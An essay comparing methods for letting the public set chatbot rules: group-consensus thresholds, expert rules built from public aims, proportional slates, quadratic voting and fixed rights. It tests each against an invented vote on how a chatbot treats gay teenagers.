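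I find the case for letting developers refuse harmful rules convincing, but it doesn't justify silence about the refusals. This discretion also protects minorities only while the developers are sympathetic to them. Meta's January 2025 policy shows that a company can weaken a protection for gay and transgender people even when no majority in a forum asked for it.

A developer could make its decisions easier to trust by announcing before a vote which results it would reject, such as a rule that denies a religious group ordinary help. It could then publish every popular proposal it rejected, with the level of support and the reason. In 2025 OpenAI published some of the proposals it had rejected and its reasons, which is more than Anthropic or Meta has done.

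## Would other ways of choosing rules have protected minorities better?

Some other methods would have protected minorities better, but mostly minorities that the organisers had already decided to protect. Requiring support in every demographic group gives a veto only to the groups the organisers list, and doesn't help anyone else. Fixed rights are the most dependable way to stop a harmful rule, although someone still has to write and interpret them.

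Researchers have tried four of the five methods below, three of them with funding from OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI. None of the trials centred on a rule about a sexual or religious minority, so this section uses an invented example to show how each method would handle such a rule.

### One restriction and one protection

Suppose 1,000 adults vote on two statements, and 50 of them are gay, lesbian or bisexual. The first statement, a restriction, is that a chatbot should not discuss same-sex relationships with teenagers. The second, a protection, is that it should answer gay teenagers' questions about relationships as fully as other teenagers'. Everyone either supports or opposes each statement.

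| Statement | Support among 950 heterosexual participants | Support among 50 gay, lesbian or bisexual participants | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 760 (80%) | 5 (10%) | 76.5% |
| Protection | 665 (70%) | 45 (90%) | 71% |

At least 475 people must support both, though no chatbot could follow both. Real votes contain similar contradictions. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) reports that Americans asked how a chatbot should handle disputed questions about vaccines showed 55% agreement with giving people "all available information" and 55% with avoiding the topic.

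A simple majority vote would adopt both statements. Group-aware consensus, with Anthropic's cut-off, would reject both if each of two opinion groups had the same mix of people. The alternatives give more varied results.

| Method | Restriction | Protection | Who can block a rule | Who decides which groups count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support in every listed group, without sexuality on the list | Ranks first, at about 76% | Ranks second, at about 71% | Any listed group | Organisers |
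| The same, with sexuality on the list | Ranks last, at 10% | Ranks first, at 70% | Any listed group | Organisers |
| Public aims, expert rules | Depends on the experts | Depends on the experts | Experts; listed groups can block aims | Organisers |
| Slate of five statements | Probably included | Probably included | Nobody | Nobody lists groups; organisers set the number of statements |
| Quadratic voting, 100 tokens each | Passes, 765 to 640 | Passes, 665 to 290 | A large enough bloc that cares a lot | Nobody lists groups; organisers hand out the tokens |
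| Fixed rights | Fails if the rights cover sexuality | Needs votes, unless the rights already include it | Whoever interprets the rights | Whoever writes the rights |

### Support in every demographic group

Konya, Schirch and their co-authors wanted rules that people on different sides of a dispute could accept. They developed chatbot guidelines on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans.

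1. Between 250 and 300 people learned about the subject, wrote answers on Remesh and voted on each other's answers.
2. Software picked the answers that did best in whichever demographic group liked them least. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, turned these into draft rules, and the organisers chose which drafts to keep.
3. Experts suggested improvements.
4. A second set of 250 to 300 people commented on the draft, and the organisers revised it.
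5. About 1,000 more people voted on the final version.

The measure in the second step is:

lowest-group agreement = the smallest agreement rate in any group on the organisers' list

If 85% of men and 60% of women agree with an answer, it scores 60%.

The final guidelines on medical advice had 75% support, those on vaccines 78% and those on wars 81%. The lowest support in any age, gender, religious, racial, educational or political group was 70%, 72% and 75% respectively. Even the vaccine guidelines had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

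These figures are much weaker evidence about small minorities. Sexuality was not among the traits, and the results Konya and colleagues print for one vaccine question divide religion only into "religious" (152 people) and "not religious" (121). Suppose ten of the 152 were Muslims, and all ten opposed a rule that 80% of the other religious participants supported. Agreement among religious people would still be about 75%, and readers could not tell from the results that every Muslim participant had opposed the rule.

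The same thing happens in the invented vote. Without sexuality on the list, the restriction scores about 76% and beats the protection. Even if gay participants made up a tenth of the youngest age group, agreement with the restriction in that group would still be 73%. If the organisers add sexuality to the list and the votes stay the same, the restriction drops to 10% and the protection wins with 70%.

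As with group-aware consensus, a small group hostile to gay people could also veto the protection, provided that the organisers had listed it.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers make many important decisions, and that "biased or ignorant facilitators" could damage the legitimacy of the process. The organisers found the experts through their own networks. Konya and colleagues suggest stricter procedures and more transparency, which would help outsiders notice a missing group but would not settle which groups should be included.

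### Public aims and expert rules

People can disagree about a rule even when they want the same thing. Two parents may both want teenagers to be safe, but one supports the restriction because he thinks the subject harms them, while the other opposes it because she thinks silence harms them. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked the public to vote only on aims and left experts to work out which rules would achieve them.

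They tested this on three types of mental health question, with about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts. Around 300 members of the public discussed what they wanted, GPT-4 drafted aims from the points of agreement, and the experts rewrote the drafts in a two-hour workshop. About 300 other people then voted on the aims. An aim passed if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every listed group. The list included religion, ethnicity, political party and excitement about AI, but not sexuality.

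The experts then helped to write between nine and 27 rules for each type of question, and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each aim:

rule's score for an aim = share of experts who think it helps − share who think it hurts

The final sets of aims had 96% to 98% support overall and at least 92% in every listed group, while a guideline on mental health from the earlier process had only 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree on what effects a rule would have. That is plausible, but aims are also easier to support because they leave out difficult details, so almost everyone can vote for keeping teenagers safe without saying what a chatbot should tell them.

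In the invented case, the public would not vote on either statement. Suppose five of the seven experts think the restriction would make teenagers less safe, one thinks it would make them safer and one expects no effect. The restriction then scores (1 − 5) ÷ 7, or −0.57, and the developer would presumably drop it. If five experts think the protection would help and none think it would hurt, it scores 0.71. The minority gets the better result even though the majority prefers the restriction. A different panel, with other views on homosexuality, could reverse both scores.

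This method works best when the disagreement is about consequences. Some people would support the restriction even if they knew it made teenagers less safe, because they think homosexuality is wrong. An aim expressing that view could pass the thresholds if it kept the restriction's 76.5% support, while an aim with the protection's 71% would fail. The experts could remove the hostile aim in their workshop, but that would overrule the public on values, which the method was supposed to leave to the public. Konya and colleagues leave conflicting wishes to future work.

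Listing more minorities would also make it harder to pass any aim. In a vote of 300 people, a 5% minority has 15 members. Suppose the organisers list ten separate groups of that size, and true support for an aim is 75% in each of the populations they come from. At least one group would fall below the threshold by chance about 80% of the time.

### A slate instead of a single list

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing a short slate of statements rather than one position that everyone accepts. The slate represents different opinions roughly in proportion to how common they are.

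With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. A language model reads what the participants wrote and drafts a statement that a group of 20 of them would all rate highly. Software sets those 20 people aside, and the model drafts another statement for 20 of the remaining 80. This continues until everyone has a statement.

If the model did this perfectly, the method would come with a mathematical guarantee. Take any group large enough to deserve its own statement whose members would all give some statement a certain rating. At least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates at least as highly. The minimum size is:

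smallest group with a guarantee = number of participants ÷ number of statements

In November 2023 Fish and colleagues tried the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They drew up five statements from the views of 100 Americans and asked another 100 to rate them. Software then matched 20 raters to each statement. Of the 100 raters, 75 felt "perfectly" represented and 18 "mostly".

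This was a fairly easy test, because four of the five statements emphasised privacy and users' control over their data. A later trial on abortion was harder. Of 100 participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But when the researchers simply asked a language model to write five statements from the same responses, 78 gave their statement one of those ratings. Much of the success may therefore come from offering people several different statements, whatever method produces them.

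The abortion trial also had an opinion minority of 5%. Five participants gave the top rating to a statement calling for abortion to be criminalised in all cases, which came from the simpler slate, and rated their assigned statement lower. The guarantee required a group of 20 people, so it did not cover them.

In the invented vote, a slate of five statements would guarantee something only to groups of at least 200. The restriction and the protection both have many more supporters than that, so the slate would probably include both. The 50 gay, lesbian and bisexual participants would need a slate of 20 to claim a statement of their own, for example that a chatbot should help teenagers find support without telling their parents. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) have since developed the method into a program called the Proportional Slate Engine, in a follow-up paper whose main title is also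 *Generative Social Choice*.

A slate gives nobody a veto and doesn't require the organisers to list the groups that matter. Its main weakness is that it describes opinions without choosing a rule. A developer could offer users different settings based on the five statements, which might suit a gay adult but not a teenager whose parents choose the settings. Otherwise the developer has to pick one of the statements, and the minority's protection depends on that choice.

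The method also relies on a language model to predict what people would think of new statements. In the abortion data, the model correctly predicted which of two ratings was higher about 87% of the time. Fish and colleagues warn that researchers still need to study and counteract the model's biases against particular groups and viewpoints. They suggest that, when the stakes are high, participants should also vote on each other's statements, so that a large group whose views the model had predicted wrongly could expose the mistake.

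### Votes that express intensity

Unlike Polis, quadratic voting lets participants show how much a statement matters to them by spending more of a limited supply of tokens on it:

number of votes = √(number of tokens spent)

One vote takes one token, two votes take four and ten votes take 100. Each extra vote takes more tokens than the last, so a few people with strong opinions can gain influence but can't easily dominate.

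In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues tested different voting arrangements among people with disabilities and people from the Global South. Participants discussed how an image generator should respond to vague prompts such as "CEO" or "nurse", which might produce stereotypes. The researchers randomly assigned them to quadratic or ranked voting, and either gave everyone the same number of tokens or gave 80% of the tokens to 20% of the people. The winning option depended on the voting arrangement. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic.

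Recruiting members of these groups specifically may have helped those groups more than the voting formula did, because they didn't have to outvote a majority.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), Sharma, Potter and colleagues recruited 114 Americans to decide how a chatbot should interpret a video of a 2020 presidential debate. They compared quadratic voting with weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote, and tested each method with equal and unequal numbers of tokens per participant. The option of providing more specific facts received the largest average share of tokens in all four arrangements, between 33% and 43%.

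Sharma and colleagues claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised people in the study significantly more influence than a traditional one-person, one-vote system. Their experiment can't support this, because none of its four arrangements used one person, one vote. They also don't compare how marginalised participants and everyone else voted, though they do compare Republicans with Democrats.

The formula may not be enough to protect a small minority, as the invented vote shows. Suppose everyone has 100 tokens for the whole ballot and can buy votes for or against a statement. Most people spend one token on each of the two statements, but the 45 gay, lesbian and bisexual opponents of the restriction spend all their tokens on defeating it, which gives them 450 votes. Heterosexual opponents add 190, but the restriction still passes by 765 votes to 640. It would fail if each heterosexual opponent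 spent four tokens instead of one, so the minority still depends on allies.

The 45 voters have also used up their tokens, so they can't vote for the protection. It still passes without them, by 665 to 290, but 42 hostile voters could defeat it by spending all their tokens against it.

Both projects recorded votes on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that votes about software running on a blockchain can change its code directly, but that this link "is broken" for AI models, which run elsewhere. A company can therefore ignore even a perfectly recorded vote unless it faces some penalty for doing so. The survey suggests that developers could put up a deposit and lose it if they failed to prove that they had followed the vote.

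### Rights that no vote can remove

The remaining option is to adopt a list of rights before the vote and discard any rule that conflicts with it, however popular. The restriction's 76.5% support would then make no difference.

The closest thing to a trial of rights as a protection for minorities comes from the collective dialogues on medical advice, vaccines and wars. Konya and colleagues had GPT-4 compare every rule in the final guidelines with every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 found no conflicts. It judged between 13% and 27% of the comparisons consistent, depending on the subject, and the rest unrelated. The check is useful, but it doesn't show how well rights protect minorities, because the guidelines covered subjects where a conflict was unlikely and the check gave no one the power to strike out a rule.

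A broad declaration also leaves a lot to interpretation. The Universal Declaration lists religion and political opinion, but not sexual orientation, among the grounds on which nobody should lose their rights, so a gay participant would have to rely on the words "other status". Its right to seek and receive information counts against the restriction, but the restriction's supporters could answer that it gives parents the right to choose the kind of education their children receive. Whoever has to decide which right matters more, whether a judge, an employee or a language model, holds the veto.

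A company could reduce this uncertainty by writing a right specifically for chatbots, such as a rule that a chatbot must not withhold information about one sexuality, religion or lawful party that it would give about another. This would block the restriction and provide most of the protection without a vote. It would still fail people the company forgot to include, such as transgender users if the rule didn't mention gender identity. The word "lawful" would also exclude supporters of a party that a government had banned.

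### Will the losers accept the result?

If a right blocks the restriction, 765 people lose a vote they thought they had won. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied what might help people accept decisions that go against them. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent".

The experiment had 181 participants and covered minimum wages, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers. Some participants, but not all, gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, some used an interactive map of other people's predicted positions. They could click on a person to hear recordings of relevant experiences, and had to explore three people with different views before seeing the decision. All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences.

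People who used the map saw the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood other people better. The map did not consistently make them more curious or more willing to engage with others, and hearing different views sometimes drew attention to divisions.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain to a majority why it can't have a rule it wants. Where a gay man can safely let strangers hear his voice, his account of how he looked for information as a teenager might help a supporter of the restriction accept its defeat more easily.

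The same technique could also persuade a minority to accept a rule that harms it. Fulay and colleagues measured what participants thought of the process, but a well-presented process can produce a bad rule. The losers in the experiment disagreed with a policy but would not necessarily have suffered under it.

### Who should set the limits?

Majoritarians, who think the side with more votes should normally win, can object that these protections let organisers choose the answer. The invented vote is good evidence for this, since adding sexuality to a list of groups reverses the ranking, and a different panel of experts could do the same. An organiser who can guess how people will vote can pick the safeguard that produces the preferred result and still call it public input. The 765 supporters of the restriction could reasonably complain that consulting them was pointless.

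Organisers also influence simple majority votes, but that is a reason to limit their discretion everywhere rather than increase it.

The rights-based reply is stronger. On this view, the number of people who want a rule doesn't settle whether they may impose it on others, and the majority had no right to take away gay teenagers' access to information. The 760 heterosexual supporters of the restriction would lose almost nothing themselves, while gay teenagers would lose information they may have no other way to get. The teenagers also had no vote, because the participants were adults.

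A majoritarian could respond that parents have a serious interest in what their children read, and that people can describe almost any preference as a right. A long enough list of rights would settle every important question before the vote. This is a good argument for keeping the list short, but a less convincing one for having no list, since guaranteeing equal access to information would still let the public decide a chatbot's tone, its handling of romance and much else.

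The majority might also agree to the limit, much as majorities in Meta's 2023 forum backed a condition protecting marginalised groups. An organiser could therefore first ask the public to approve a short list of rights in general terms, then apply it to every later vote. Some people who approved the list would probably be annoyed when it blocked a rule they liked, but they would have helped to set the limit.

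This compromise fails if the public rejects the list. A majoritarian would then let the vote on the restriction go ahead without the list. A defender of rights would keep it anyway, and should tell participants so before they vote.
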